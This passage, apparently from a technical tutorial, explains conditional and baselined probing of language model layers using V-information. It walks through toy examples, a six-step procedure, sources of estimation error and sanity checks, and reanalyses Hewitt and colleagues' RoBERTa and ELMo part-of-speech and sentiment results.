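Layer 1 scores half a bit higher than layer 2 under subtraction and half a bit lower under conditioning. Subtraction makes layer 2 look no better than the baseline, although layer 2 holds the bit that the baseline lacks.

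The ranking also reverses when measured by accuracy. The baseline alone gets the pair right 50% of the time. Layer 1 gets it right 89% of the time with or without the baseline, while layer 2 gets it right 50% of the time alone and 100% with the baseline. The baselined scores are therefore 39 points for layer 1 and 0 for layer 2, and the conditional scores are 39 and 50.

Real layers can also switch rank, though the differences are smaller. In Hewitt and colleagues' part-of-speech results for RoBERTa, layer 1 scores 0.016 bits higher than layer 12 under subtraction but 0.025 bits lower under conditioning.

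### What the gap can mean

Garg describes the gap as information about the target that the baseline carries and the layer has discarded. This is true of layer 2, which contains no information about $a$, but the same three losses (1 bit with the baseline alone, 1 bit with the layer alone, 0 bits with both together) can arise in other ways.

Suppose the layer holds $c$, a random bit $k$, and the exclusive-or of $a$ and $k$. The exclusive-or of the last two is $a$, so the layer has lost no information. A linear probe cannot compute this exclusive-or, however, and its losses are again 1, 1 and 0 bits. The gap now measures how hard $a$ is to extract, and it would vanish with a multilayer probe.

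The earlier exclusive-or example, with a multilayer probe, also has losses of 1, 1 and 0 bits. There the layer has nothing to discard, and the whole gap comes from combining the two inputs.

Those three losses alone cannot distinguish the cases, but other measurements can help. One is $H_V(Y)$, the loss with no input, which is 2 bits for the pair and 1 bit for the exclusive-or. Subtracting the baseline's loss from it gives the baseline's V-information, $I_V(B \to Y)$. A gap larger than that cannot come only from the layer losing baseline information, since a layer cannot lose more than the baseline has. In the earlier example of a noisy label, the gap is 1 bit but the baseline's V-information is only half a bit.

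To distinguish missing information from information that is hard to extract, a researcher can try a stronger probe or train a probe to recover the baseline itself from the layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) took the second approach with BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They tried to match each contextual vector to its own input vector among all the input vectors of the same text. Picking the nearest one worked well up to layer 4 and then steadily less well. When they first applied a learned linear map, the nearest vector was the right one for 93% of tokens even at the last layer, so most of the apparent loss was a change in how the information was encoded. The test was fairly easy, since each vector had to be matched within a text of 58 tokens on average, not against the whole vocabulary.

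For decoder-only Transformers, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, a mathematical result almost entirely rules out literal loss of information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one over the random initial weights, different prompts have different vectors at the last token, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. They also made billions of comparisons across six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

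A vector in such a model therefore determines the word at its position and all the words before it. With unlimited predictors, a word-identity baseline would add nothing to any layer, so a positive gap must come from the probe's limits or from estimation error. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

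The theorem does not cover RoBERTa or BERT, where each position also depends on later ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* assumes the same property for BERT, arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact match between two vectors would be extraordinarily unlikely. That seems plausible, so it is risky to conclude from a gap measured with linear probes that the layer has lost information about the word.

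Even with unlimited predictors, there is no agreed way to divide the gap into what is unique to the baseline and what is synergy. Layer 2 is a well-known test case because its label is a copy of two independent bits. The first measure of shared information, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, counts one bit as shared between the two sources, so the baseline has no unique information and the whole gap is synergy. Critics soon objected that independent bits should share nothing, which fits the intuition that $a$ is unique to the baseline. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on the best one.

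### When the scores agree

The two scores are equal exactly when $I_V(B \to Y \mid R) = 0$, meaning the baseline adds nothing to the layer. When this condition holds for Shannon information, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* calls the layer a Markov blanket between the baseline and the label. The condition is not symmetric. In the example, layer 1 meets it because the baseline adds nothing to layer 1, even though layer 1 adds half a bit to the baseline.

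*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves that subtracting the baseline and conditioning on it give the same score when the predictors are unrestricted and the baseline is a function of the layer. For the scores to agree under a restricted family of predictors, the family must also be able to compute that function as part of its prediction. Linear probes can do this when the baseline is a linear function of the layer.

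In the earlier example of $x$ and $x^2$, now let $x$ be the layer and $x^2$ the baseline. The baseline is a function of the layer, but one that a linear probe cannot compute. The probe extracts no information about the label from $x$ and all of it from $x^2$, so the baselined score is −0.918 bits and the conditional score is zero.

This limits how far the 2020 result applies in practice. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the paper's method, despite its conditional interpretation, amounts to training one probe on the representation and another on the baseline. With real probes, this procedure estimates the baselined score, which can differ from the conditional score even if the underlying Shannon quantities are equal.

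Garg ran both comparisons on Othello-GPT, a Transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The baseline recorded which player had placed each disc, but not the flips that later moves cause. Linear probes predicted the state of each square, either in absolute terms (black, white or empty) or relative to the player (mine, theirs or empty). The table gives accuracies in per cent. Scores are in percentage points and were computed from the rounded accuracies.

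| Labels | Baseline | Layer | Both | Baselined score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 76.8 | 74.5 | 76.7 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 80.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 17.8 | 18.1 |

For the relative labels, the layer provides nearly everything the probe could get from the baseline, so the two scores are nearly equal. For the absolute labels, the scores differ by about two points, but neither is evidence that the layer adds to the baseline. The conditional score of −0.1 is small enough to attribute to estimation error.

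Subtraction and conditioning can also give different scores but rank two layers in the same order. If the baseline would add the same amount to each layer, both layers score higher under conditioning by that amount.

### Choosing a score by its purpose

Someone who plans to use one layer with no other input should compare the losses from using each layer alone. In the two-bit example, layer 1 is the right choice because it leaves half a bit of uncertainty, while layer 2 leaves a whole bit. If the system will also receive $a$, layer 2 is the better choice because together they leave no uncertainty.

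*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) selects a single layer of a vision-language-action model, a kind of model that controls robots, for a probe that estimates how far a task has progressed. The researchers trained a separate probe on each layer of the model's language-model component, Gemma. The probes' $R^2$ was below zero in layers 0 to 4 and about 0.33 to 0.39 across the middle and deep layers, with a decline at the final layer. The researchers chose layer 10, partly for its high $R^2$ and partly because its probe responded strongly when they changed the target named in the instruction. Standalone scores were the right ones to compare because the probe would read that layer by itself. Subtracting a baseline would have left the order by $R^2$ unchanged but shown how much of the score was available from something simpler.

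Conditional probing suits a researcher who wants to know what a layer adds beyond the word itself, because the baselined score is lower when the layer lacks information that the word already provides.

The choice is less obvious when the question is about the network's own computation. Hewitt's argument for conditioning assumes that the word is always available to combine with the layer. The researcher has the word, but the network's next layer receives only the vectors from the layer below, and the word may be hard to extract from them. A standalone probe is also limited to the layer's vectors, so it better approximates what the next layer can use. It is still only a rough guide, because the next layer is not a linear classifier and can also use the vectors at other positions.

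Reporting both scores takes little extra work. A researcher who has already done baselined probing has the losses from probes on the baseline and on each layer, and needs only one more probe per layer, trained on the baseline and the layer together.

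## How to run a conditional probe

The running example is probing RoBERTa for part of speech, with layer 0 as the baseline $B$, layer 8 as the representation $R$, and linear probes as the family $V$. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the property, the baseline and the predictive family before looking at any scores.
2. Split the labelled text into training, validation and test parts, keeping each sentence whole.
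3. Run the text through the frozen network and save two vectors for every word, $b$ from the baseline and $r$ from the layer.
4. Train a probe on the joined vector $[b;r]$ by minimising log loss on the training words. Use the validation words to decide when to stop and how strongly to regularise.
5. Train a second probe from scratch on $[b;\mathbf{0}]$, where a vector of zeros takes the place of $r$. Use the same words and the same range of settings.
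6. Compute the log loss of both probes on the same test words, and subtract the joined probe's loss from the baseline probe's loss.

With $f_B$ for the baseline probe, $f_{BR}$ for the joined probe and $n$ test words, the score is

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log_2 f_{BR}[b_i,r_i](y_i) - \log_2 f_B[b_i,\mathbf{0}](y_i)\Big).$$

In the example, Hewitt and colleagues obtained losses of 0.336 bits for the baseline and 0.108 bits for the two layers together, so layer 8 adds about 0.23 bits.

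Most of the work is in the third step, because the network and the labelled corpus divide text differently. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, so Hewitt and colleagues used characters to match the pieces to the corpus's words, then averaged the vectors of each word's pieces. Their corpus, OntoNotes, also writes some symbols as codes, such as "-LCB-" for a curly bracket, so they restored more natural text before running the network. For sentiment, which has one label per sentence, they averaged the word vectors over the sentence. This makes the layer-zero baseline a bag of words, which doesn't record word order.

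They trained with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, starting from a learning rate of 0.001 and halving it after every epoch that didn't produce a new lowest validation loss. Their published scores come from the development sets. A separate test set is safer, because any decision based on a set of words makes the losses on those words look slightly too good. Choosing the best of twelve layers and reporting its score on the same words used to choose it causes the same problem.

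The zeros in the fifth step are only a placeholder, and a probe on $B$ alone, as in Hewitt's blog post, serves equally well.

The second probe needs its own training. If we train only the joined probe and set $r$ to zero at test time, the loss without $R$ will usually be higher than that of the best probe on $B$, because the weights for $B$ were trained alongside $R$. We would then overestimate what the layer adds. *VIG* (2026) does use a single network, with and without the image, to measure how much an image reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token. It lists the unfamiliar text-only input as one reason its estimates can violate inequalities that hold for true entropies.

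### Accuracy and F1 in place of log loss

The same two probes also give a difference in accuracy, or in F1, a score that combines the share of predicted items that are right with the share of true items found. Hewitt allows any of these measures, but only log loss gives an estimate of conditional V-information.

The layer can add information without improving accuracy. Suppose a word is a noun 75% of the time, and the layer separates its occurrences into two equal groups, one 95% nouns and the other 55%. "Noun" is still the best guess in both groups, so accuracy stays at 75%, but the log loss falls from 0.81 to 0.64 bits.

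Accuracy can also fall when $R$ is added, even with unlimited data. Training minimises log loss, and in a restricted family of predictors, the one with the lowest log loss may not make the fewest errors. The proof that conditional V-information cannot be negative therefore does not extend to accuracy.

The choice of metric can change which layer scores best. In Hewitt and colleagues' sentiment results for RoBERTa, layer 7 joined to layer zero has the lowest log loss, 0.451 bits, but layers 5 and 6 have higher accuracy, 87.5% against 86.9%. For named entities, they computed F1 over whole names, so a probe that labels only one word of "New York" correctly gets no credit for the name, while log loss scores each word separately.

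Training needs more care when the metric is log loss. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tuned four language models for ten epochs to predict whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth epoch, the estimated V-information on test data was at its lowest for every model, although accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. The models had started to assign lower probability to the correct label long before they started to predict the wrong one. Early stopping should therefore use validation log loss, even if the researcher also plans to report accuracy.

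### What a linear probe on joined vectors can express

Before the softmax, a linear probe on $[b;r]$ gives each label $y$ a score that is a sum:

$$s_y(b,r) = w_{B,y}\cdot b + w_{R,y}\cdot r + c_y.$$

The first term depends only on the baseline and the second only on the layer. Because probabilities are proportional to $e^{s_y}$, adding scores multiplies odds. Suppose one coordinate of $r$ records whether the previous word is "the", and the probe uses it to multiply the odds of noun against verb by 50, whatever the current word is. If "record" alone has odds of 3 to 1 in favour of noun, they become 150 to 1. If "go" alone has odds of 1 to 200, they become 1 to 4.

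This is sometimes exactly right. By Bayes' rule, if $R$ is independent of the word $w$ once the tag is known, then

$$p(y \mid w,r) \propto p(y \mid w)\,p(r \mid y),$$

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is a sum of a word part and a layer part. A linear probe can match it whenever those parts are linear in the two vectors.

The linear probe cannot use a feature whose meaning depends on the word, such as the earlier flag for an unusual tag. It could use that flag if it also received every product of a coordinate of $b$ with a coordinate of $r$, but if both vectors have 768 coordinates, as in RoBERTa-base, this adds 589,824 inputs.

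The restriction is less severe than it sounds, because the network has already combined the word with its context in computing $r$. If the layer stores the tag linearly, the probe doesn't need to compute any interaction. One reason Hewitt gives for choosing linear probes is that they can't learn non-linear combinations of features, so a positive score means that the network did the combining. A score of zero is harder to interpret, but repeating both probes with a hidden layer is an easy way to check whether an interaction was the obstacle.

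### Word identity or layer zero as the baseline

Both baselines are meant to represent the word without its context. Word identity is usually a one-hot vector, with one coordinate per vocabulary word, set to 1 for the current word and 0 for all others. Multiplying $W_B$ by this vector gives the column for word $w$. If that column holds the values $\log p(y \mid w)$ and $c$ is zero, the softmax returns the tag distribution of $w$. (A tag that never occurs with the word needs a score of minus infinity, which the probe can only approach.) So restricting the probe to be linear doesn't matter for one-hot words, and $H_V(Y \mid B)$ equals the Shannon entropy $H(Y \mid W)$, where $W$ is the word.

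Now let $R$ be a mere re-encoding of the word, $R = g(W)$, with no information from the rest of the sentence. No predictor can beat the Shannon entropy, so

$$H_V(Y \mid B,R) \ge H(Y \mid W) = H_V(Y \mid B),$$

and the conditional V-information is zero. Any positive value must come from context.

A layer-zero baseline does not give this guarantee. With 768 numbers per vector and 17 tags, the baseline probe has about 13,000 weights for the whole vocabulary, so it cannot set each word's tag distribution separately. A representation that only re-encodes the baseline can therefore score above zero, as in the example of $x$ and $x^2$.

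In theory, that makes word identity the better choice. But with real data, a one-hot probe learns about each word only from that word's own occurrences, so training never updates the column for a word missing from the training text. The layer may still encode that the unknown word ends in "-ly", which lets a probe guess that it is an adverb. The layer then gets credit for this information, even though it is about the word and not its context.

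*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* shows how large the effect can be. Its probes were multilayer networks that predicted part of speech in eleven languages from two kinds of word-level input, word identity and fastText vectors. The fastText vectors are pre-trained and draw on the letter sequences inside a word. The table gives test losses in bits for four of the languages.

| Language | Training words | Word identity | fastText | Difference |
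|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 1.10 |

A fastText vector is a function of the word, so it cannot contain more Shannon information about the tag than the word does. With unlimited data and unrestricted probes, the loss for word identity would be no higher than the loss for fastText, but it is higher in all eleven languages. Apart from sampling noise in the test set, the entire difference is therefore estimation error in the word-identity baseline, and the true error could be larger. For English, BERT's lead is 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.41 bits over word identity. Those figures come from subtraction, but conditional probing starts from the same baseline loss and so has the same problem.

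Layer zero seems the better default because it has a vector for every word, including words missing from the probe's training data, and the probe can apply what it learns about one word to others with similar vectors. A researcher who wants to rule out re-encoding can then repeat the comparison with word identity as the baseline, scoring only test words that occur often in the training data. If the layer still has an advantage on these words, it likely comes from context. The average over these words is enough for this purpose, although Ethayarajh and colleagues caution that an average over a slice of the data is not the V-information of that slice, because the probe was fitted to the whole distribution.

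Another option is to join both baselines into a single $B$. The one-hot part preserves the guarantee in the limit of infinite data, and the embedding covers rare words when data is limited. Replacing some of the rarest training words with a shared "unknown" symbol helps the probe learn what to predict for unseen words.

### Where estimation error comes from

The test loss of a trained probe differs from the V-entropy in two ways. The probe is not quite the best in its family, which adds an excess loss that is never negative, and the test words are only a sample. If $e_B$ and $e_{BR}$ are the excess losses of the two probes, then

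$$\hat I = I_V(R \to Y \mid B) + e_B - e_{BR} + \text{sampling noise}.$$

Leaving sampling noise aside, the estimate is negative whenever $e_{BR}$ exceeds $e_B$ by more than the layer really adds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* derives a similar expression for its own measure, the Shannon information that BERT adds to a word-level baseline. That quantity cannot be negative either, but with fastText as the baseline, the estimate for part of speech was negative in six of the eleven languages. This happened even though the researchers trained 50 probes for every estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

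Hewitt and colleagues' results contain smaller violations. The conditional score should never be lower than the baselined score, but for sentiment in ELMo's first contextual layer, the conditional score is 0.17 bits and the baselined score is 0.18. In RoBERTa, the sentiment loss is 0.549 bits for layers 0 and 4 together and 0.545 for layer 4 alone.

The joined probe tends to have the larger excess because it has more weights to fit. Under a standard large-sample approximation, which assumes a well-specified model without regularisation, the expected excess loss is $k/(2N\ln 2)$ bits for $k$ free parameters and $N$ independent training examples. Adding a vector of 768 numbers to a probe with 17 tags adds $768 \times 16 = 12{,}288$ free parameters (one tag's weights are redundant because only differences between scores matter). These parameters add about 0.009 bits of expected excess loss with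 a million training words and about 0.09 bits with 100,000. An excess of 0.09 bits would hide much of what RoBERTa's layers add for part of speech.

Scoring on the training words instead reverses the error. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) proves that the conditional entropy computed from a sample is, on average, no higher than the true value, and that this average cannot fall as the sample grows. With one-hot words, for example, a word that occurs once in the training data has only one tag there, so a probe can predict that tag perfectly even if the word is ambiguous.

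On average, the lowest attainable training loss is at or below the V-entropy, and the test loss is at or above it. The baseline's training loss minus the joined probe's test loss is therefore, on average, a lower bound on the conditional V-information, and the baseline's test loss minus the joined probe's training loss is an upper bound. These bounds require probes trained to their minimum loss without a regularization penalty. A wide gap between the bounds is a sign that there is too little data for the probe.

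### Regularisation and scale

Rescaling an input does not change the V-entropy of a linear family, since the weights can shrink or grow to compensate, but scale does matter when training penalises large weights. If the coordinates of $r$ are ten times as large as those of $b$, the probe needs weights only a tenth as large to get the same effect from $r$, and a penalty on squared weights is a hundredth as large. The penalty then favours the layer over the baseline. Early stopping can have a similar effect, because training changes the probe's scores faster through larger inputs.

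The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate of the embeddings and layer vectors to mean 0 and variance 1, using the training data, and to tune the penalty for each probe separately. One can also give $W_B$ and $W_R$ separate penalties. One-hot coordinates are an exception, because a rare word's coordinate has a tiny variance, and standardising it makes its value very large when the word occurs. The penalty then barely constrains the weights for rare words, where overfitting is worst.

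The theory still holds with a fixed limit on the size of the weights, because a probe can still ignore $R$ by setting $W_R$ to zero, which only makes the weights smaller. But the limit weakens the guarantee for word identity, because a probe with limited weights cannot give every word an arbitrary tag distribution. A re-encoding of the word may then again appear to add information.

### Do the generalisation bounds carry over?

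For a single input $X$, Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the true V-information and an estimate from $N$ examples. They assume that the log-probabilities of every predictor in the family lie between $-M$ and $M$. Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\big|I_V(X \to Y) - \hat I_V(X \to Y)\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how closely the family's log-probabilities can fit random plus and minus signs. It typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

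The same bound holds for the conditional estimate, using the complexity of the two-input family. Xu and colleagues bound the errors of $H_V(Y \mid X)$ and $H_V(Y)$ separately and add them. Their first step applies directly to the joined probe, with the pair $(B,R)$ in place of $X$. For the baseline probe, optional ignorance ensures that every predictor with $R$ held constant matches one in the full family that ignores $R$. The restricted predictors are therefore no more complex than the full family, which is the argument Xu and colleagues use for $H_V(Y)$.

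The theorem's assumptions are harder to meet in practice. A softmax probe with weights of unlimited size can give a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite $M$ exists unless the researcher limits the weights and the inputs. The theorem also requires independent examples, but neighbouring words are not independent. Finally, it concerns the lowest possible losses on the sample itself, whereas the procedure above uses the losses of trained probes on new words.

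The guarantee is also loose. If no probability falls below about 0.001, so that $M$ is 10 bits, and if $N$ is a million and $\delta$ is 0.025, the second term alone is 0.054 bits. The part-of-speech losses for RoBERTa's layer zero joined to each of layers 3 to 11 differ by at most 0.003 bits, so the bound cannot help rank those layers.

Testing is harder without a restriction on the predictors. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) studies how many samples are enough to tell whether a Shannon conditional mutual information is zero or above some threshold. The bound depends on the number of values each variable can take. A layer's vectors rarely repeat, so that number is enormous and an unrestricted test is impractical.

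### Checks on the result

The simplest check is to use a second copy of the baseline as $R$. For linear probes, the true score is then exactly zero, so any nonzero score is error. In Hewitt and colleagues' results, the loss with two copies of layer zero differs from the loss with one copy by at most 0.002 bits on the four word-level properties and by 0.004 bits on sentiment. Differences of that size between layers are therefore weak evidence that the layers really differ.

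Training the probe with several random seeds shows how much the score depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples. For a linear probe the spread should be small, because log loss is convex in the weights and has no poor local minima. A large spread suggests that training stopped too early. Probes with hidden layers can reach different solutions, so their spread should be reported with the result. Running several seeds on the same data cannot reveal errors that all the runs share, such as overfitting to the same training words.

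For the uncertainty from the test sample, the right unit is the difference on each word,

$$d_i = \log_2 f_{BR}[b_i,r_i](y_i) - \log_2 f_B[b_i,\mathbf{0}](y_i),$$

whose average is the score. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for a single input pointwise V-information. It can be negative for an individual word even when the average is positive. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$, an approximate 95% interval is $\hat I \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$.

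Pairing the losses makes the interval much narrower, because a word that is hard for one probe is usually hard for the other. Suppose both losses have a standard deviation of 0.6 bits and a correlation of 0.9. With 10,000 test words, the standard error of the difference between the average losses is 0.0085 bits if the averages are treated as independent and 0.0027 bits if the losses are paired. To compare two layers, a researcher should pair the losses of their joined probes instead of checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

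The formula treats words as independent, so its interval is too narrow for running text. Resampling whole sentences fixes this. The researcher draws sentences from the test set with replacement, recomputes the average, repeats this about a thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same method works for F1, which has no $d_i$ because it is not an average over words. Both intervals describe only the two trained probes and do not correct for a probe that is far from the best in its family.

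Shuffling $R$ tests for that kind of error. The researcher randomly reassigns the layer's vectors among all the words, separately in the training, validation and test data. $R$ is then independent of the word and its tag, so the true score is zero, but the joined probe still has to fit its extra weights. A score of $-0.02$ bits after shuffling suggests that the added width lowers the score by about that much, and that a real layer scoring zero may still add something. A clearly positive score after shuffling points to a mistake, such as an undertrained baseline probe.

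A finer version reassigns vectors only among occurrences of the same word. *WolfSociety* (2026), a study of simulated financial agents, uses this kind of shuffle to estimate the bias in its conditional mutual information estimate. It shuffles one variable among samples with the same value of the conditioning variable, averages the result over 16 shuffles, subtracts that average from the original estimate, and sets negative results to zero. Its estimator uses sample frequencies, so it tends to be too high. Held-out probe losses can err in either direction, and setting negative scores to zero would hide evidence of how noisy the scores are.

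When layer zero is the baseline, the within-word shuffle also tests for re-encoding. A shuffled vector still encodes the word, but its context comes from a different sentence. If the joined probe still beats layer zero after shuffling, the gain must come from information about the word that the linear probe could not extract from the embedding. Only the part of the original score that disappears after shuffling is evidence of context. Words that occur once in a split keep their true context because they have no other vector to swap with, so the researcher should leave them out of both the shuffled and unshuffled runs.

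## How conditioning changes layer-wise findings

In 2018 and 2019, several groups probed language models layer by layer and found part of speech most accessible in the lower or middle layers. Conditioning on layer zero changes the layer-wise results considerably for part of speech, and much less for the other properties Hewitt and colleagues tested.

### The earlier picture

In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained bidirectional language models using a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer Transformer and a sixteen-layer convolutional network, in which each layer combines the vectors of nearby words. Linear probes for part of speech did best on the first layer of the LSTM, the second of the Transformer and the third of the convolutional network, with accuracies between 97.2% and 97.4%. The best layers for predicting phrase structure were the same or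 higher, and the best for matching a pronoun to the noun it refers to were near the top. Peters and colleagues concluded that all three architectures build a hierarchy, from the form of the word through local syntax to longer-range relations.

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) ran linear probes for seventeen tasks on every layer of several models, including ELMo and BERT. In the LSTM models, the first contextual layer was consistently the best. In the Transformers, the best layer varied by task but was usually near the middle. Their baseline was GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors trained separately from the models. A probe on GloVe tagged 90.5% of *Wall Street Journal* words correctly, compared with 97.3% for ELMo's best layer.

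They attributed the decline in higher layers to a trade-off. A vector has a fixed size, so a layer that specialises in the model's training task has less room for other information. They tested this by training a new output layer on each layer of the ELMo models to predict the neighbouring words. In the LSTMs, higher layers were better at this and worse at the probing tasks. In the Transformer version, the top layer was best at predicting words, but the layers below it showed no steady improvement. The trade-off explains why a deep layer might lose information about part of speech, but not whether that information is available from the word alone or added by the context.

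Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, studied eight tasks on BERT, mainly the 24-layer version. They found that part of speech came first, followed by phrase structure, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language-processing software ran these steps in roughly the same order, each using the results of the one before. The order holds only on average. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a place, and relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying it as the thing being smoked.

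### Cumulative scoring

A probe on a single layer cannot show where a label first becomes predictable, because the information may be spread over several layers and later layers may discard it. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained a series of probes, each with access to every layer up to a given one. The probe $P^{(\ell)}$ receives a weighted sum of the vectors from layers 0 to $\ell$,

$$\gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} s_k\, h^{(k)},$$

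where training sets the overall scale $\gamma$ and the weights $s_k$, which are positive and sum to one. The differential score of a layer is the improvement that comes from adding it:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}).$$

They summarised each task by its expected layer, the average of the layer numbers from 1 upwards weighted by their differential scores. Suppose the probes score 89, 94, 96 and 97 with layers up to 0, 1, 2 and 3. The gains are 5, 2 and 1, so the expected layer is $(1\cdot 5 + 2\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 1)/8 = 1.5$. The 89 points from layer zero do not count. (That figure is realistic, since 89% of part-of-speech tags in their data were already correct at layer zero.)

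Cumulative scoring resembles conditional probing because every probe in the series has layer zero, so a higher layer only needs to supply what is missing. The connection is exact if the score is log loss and one family of predictors accepts all the layers as separate inputs. Writing $R_k$ for layer $k$, the chain rule for conditional V-information gives

$$I_V(R_1,\dots,R_\ell \to Y \mid R_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} I_V(R_k \to Y \mid R_0,\dots,R_{k-1}).$$

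Each differential score corresponds to one term of the sum, and each term conditions a layer on all the layers below it. Hewitt and colleagues condition only on layer zero.

Suppose layer 3 resolves the part-of-speech tag of every ambiguous word and all later layers preserve this information. Cumulative scoring attributes the whole gain to layer 3 and none to the later layers, while conditioning on layer zero gives layer 3 and every later layer the same high score. If layer 10 instead loses the information, its conditional score falls, but the cumulative score does not change because the probe can still use layer 3. Cumulative scoring therefore locates where information first appears, while conditioning on layer zero measures how much of it each layer still makes accessible.

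The correspondence with Tenney and colleagues' actual scores is looser because they used F1 and a weighted sum of the layers' vectors. With a sum, the probe must treat every layer's vector the same way except for one overall weight per layer, while a linear probe on joined vectors has a separate weight for each coordinate of each layer. Some of their differential scores were also negative, especially in the last one or two layers, which they attribute to overfitting.

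When Tenney and colleagues gave a probe access to all 24 layers, the largest weights $s_k$ were mostly on layers 9 to 20, whereas the largest differential scores for many tasks were in layers 1 to 7. They suggest that simple cues are enough for most words in the early layers, and that harder cases need later layers.

### The 2021 case study

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang raised the question of whether ELMo's first contextual layer does better than its second on part of speech because word identity is easier to extract from the first. Hewitt and colleagues took up this question by conditioning on layer zero. This gives the probe the word embedding alongside whichever layer is being tested, which removes any advantage the first layer has from making word identity easier to extract.

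The experiments used linear probes to test ELMo and the 12-layer RoBERTa-base for five properties: coarse part-of-speech tags (a set of 17), finer part-of-speech tags specific to English, dependency labels, named entities, and whether a sentence's sentiment was positive or negative. The baseline was each model's layer zero. Data for the first four properties came from OntoNotes 5, using the standard split from a 2012 shared task, with dependency labels converted automatically from phrase-structure trees. The sentiment data came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

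For ELMo, the scores in bits were as follows.

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

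With conditioning, layer 1 stays ahead on syntax, but its lead falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits on coarse tags, from 0.04 to 0.01 on fine tags, and from 0.18 to 0.13 on dependency labels. As suspected, word identity accounts for part of the difference between the layers, but not all of it.

RoBERTa has more layers, so the effect of depth is easier to see. Each cell below gives the baselined score and then the conditional score, in bits. Both scores are calculated from the published losses, with the layer-zero probe as the baseline.

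| Layer | Part of speech, coarse | Part of speech, fine | Dependency label | Named entity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 / 0.195 | 0.186 / 0.190 | 0.641 / 0.705 | 0.175 / 0.181 | −0.002 / 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.217 / 0.221 | 0.205 / 0.211 | 0.792 / 0.822 | 0.203 / 0.207 | 0.013 / 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.218 / 0.226 | 0.211 / 0.217 | 0.833 / 0.859 | 0.219 / 0.222 | 0.069 / 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.219 / 0.227 | 0.212 / 0.218 | 0.841 / 0.875 | 0.224 / 0.227 | 0.098 / 0.094 |
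| 5 | 0.217 / 0.226 | 0.208 / 0.219 | 0.836 / 0.866 | 0.224 / 0.228 | 0.154 / 0.169 |
| 6 | 0.215 / 0.227 | 0.205 / 0.218 | 0.823 / 0.855 | 0.224 / 0.226 | 0.159 / 0.159 |
| 7 | 0.210 / 0.227 | 0.199 / 0.217 | 0.828 / 0.859 | 0.221 / 0.225 | 0.181 / 0.192 |
| 8 | 0.207 / 0.228 | 0.200 / 0.219 | 0.835 / 0.870 | 0.223 / 0.220 | 0.176 / 0.181 |
| 9 | 0.205 / 0.227 | 0.195 / 0.219 | 0.815 / 0.854 | 0.218 / 0.224 | 0.149 / 0.154 |
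| 10 | 0.198 / 0.226 | 0.188 / 0.217 | 0.791 / 0.832 | 0.214 / 0.214 | 0.135 / 0.139 |
| 11 | 0.182 / 0.225 | 0.175 / 0.217 | 0.763 / 0.814 | 0.207 / 0.216 | 0.116 / 0.118 |
| 12 | 0.175 / 0.220 | 0.162 / 0.212 | 0.722 / 0.786 | 0.200 / 0.206 | 0.060 / 0.080 |
| Fall from best layer to layer 12 | 0.044 / 0.008 | 0.050 / 0.007 | 0.119 / 0.089 | 0.024 / 0.022 | 0.121 / 0.112 |

As in earlier findings, the baselined scores for coarse part of speech peak at layer 4 and then decline, with layer 12 the worst of the twelve. With conditioning, the scores barely decline, and layer 12 is almost level with layer 2. The conditional scores plateau from layer 3 to layer 11, where they are all within 0.003 bits of each other, so the slightly higher score at layer 8 doesn't show that the peak has moved from layer 4.

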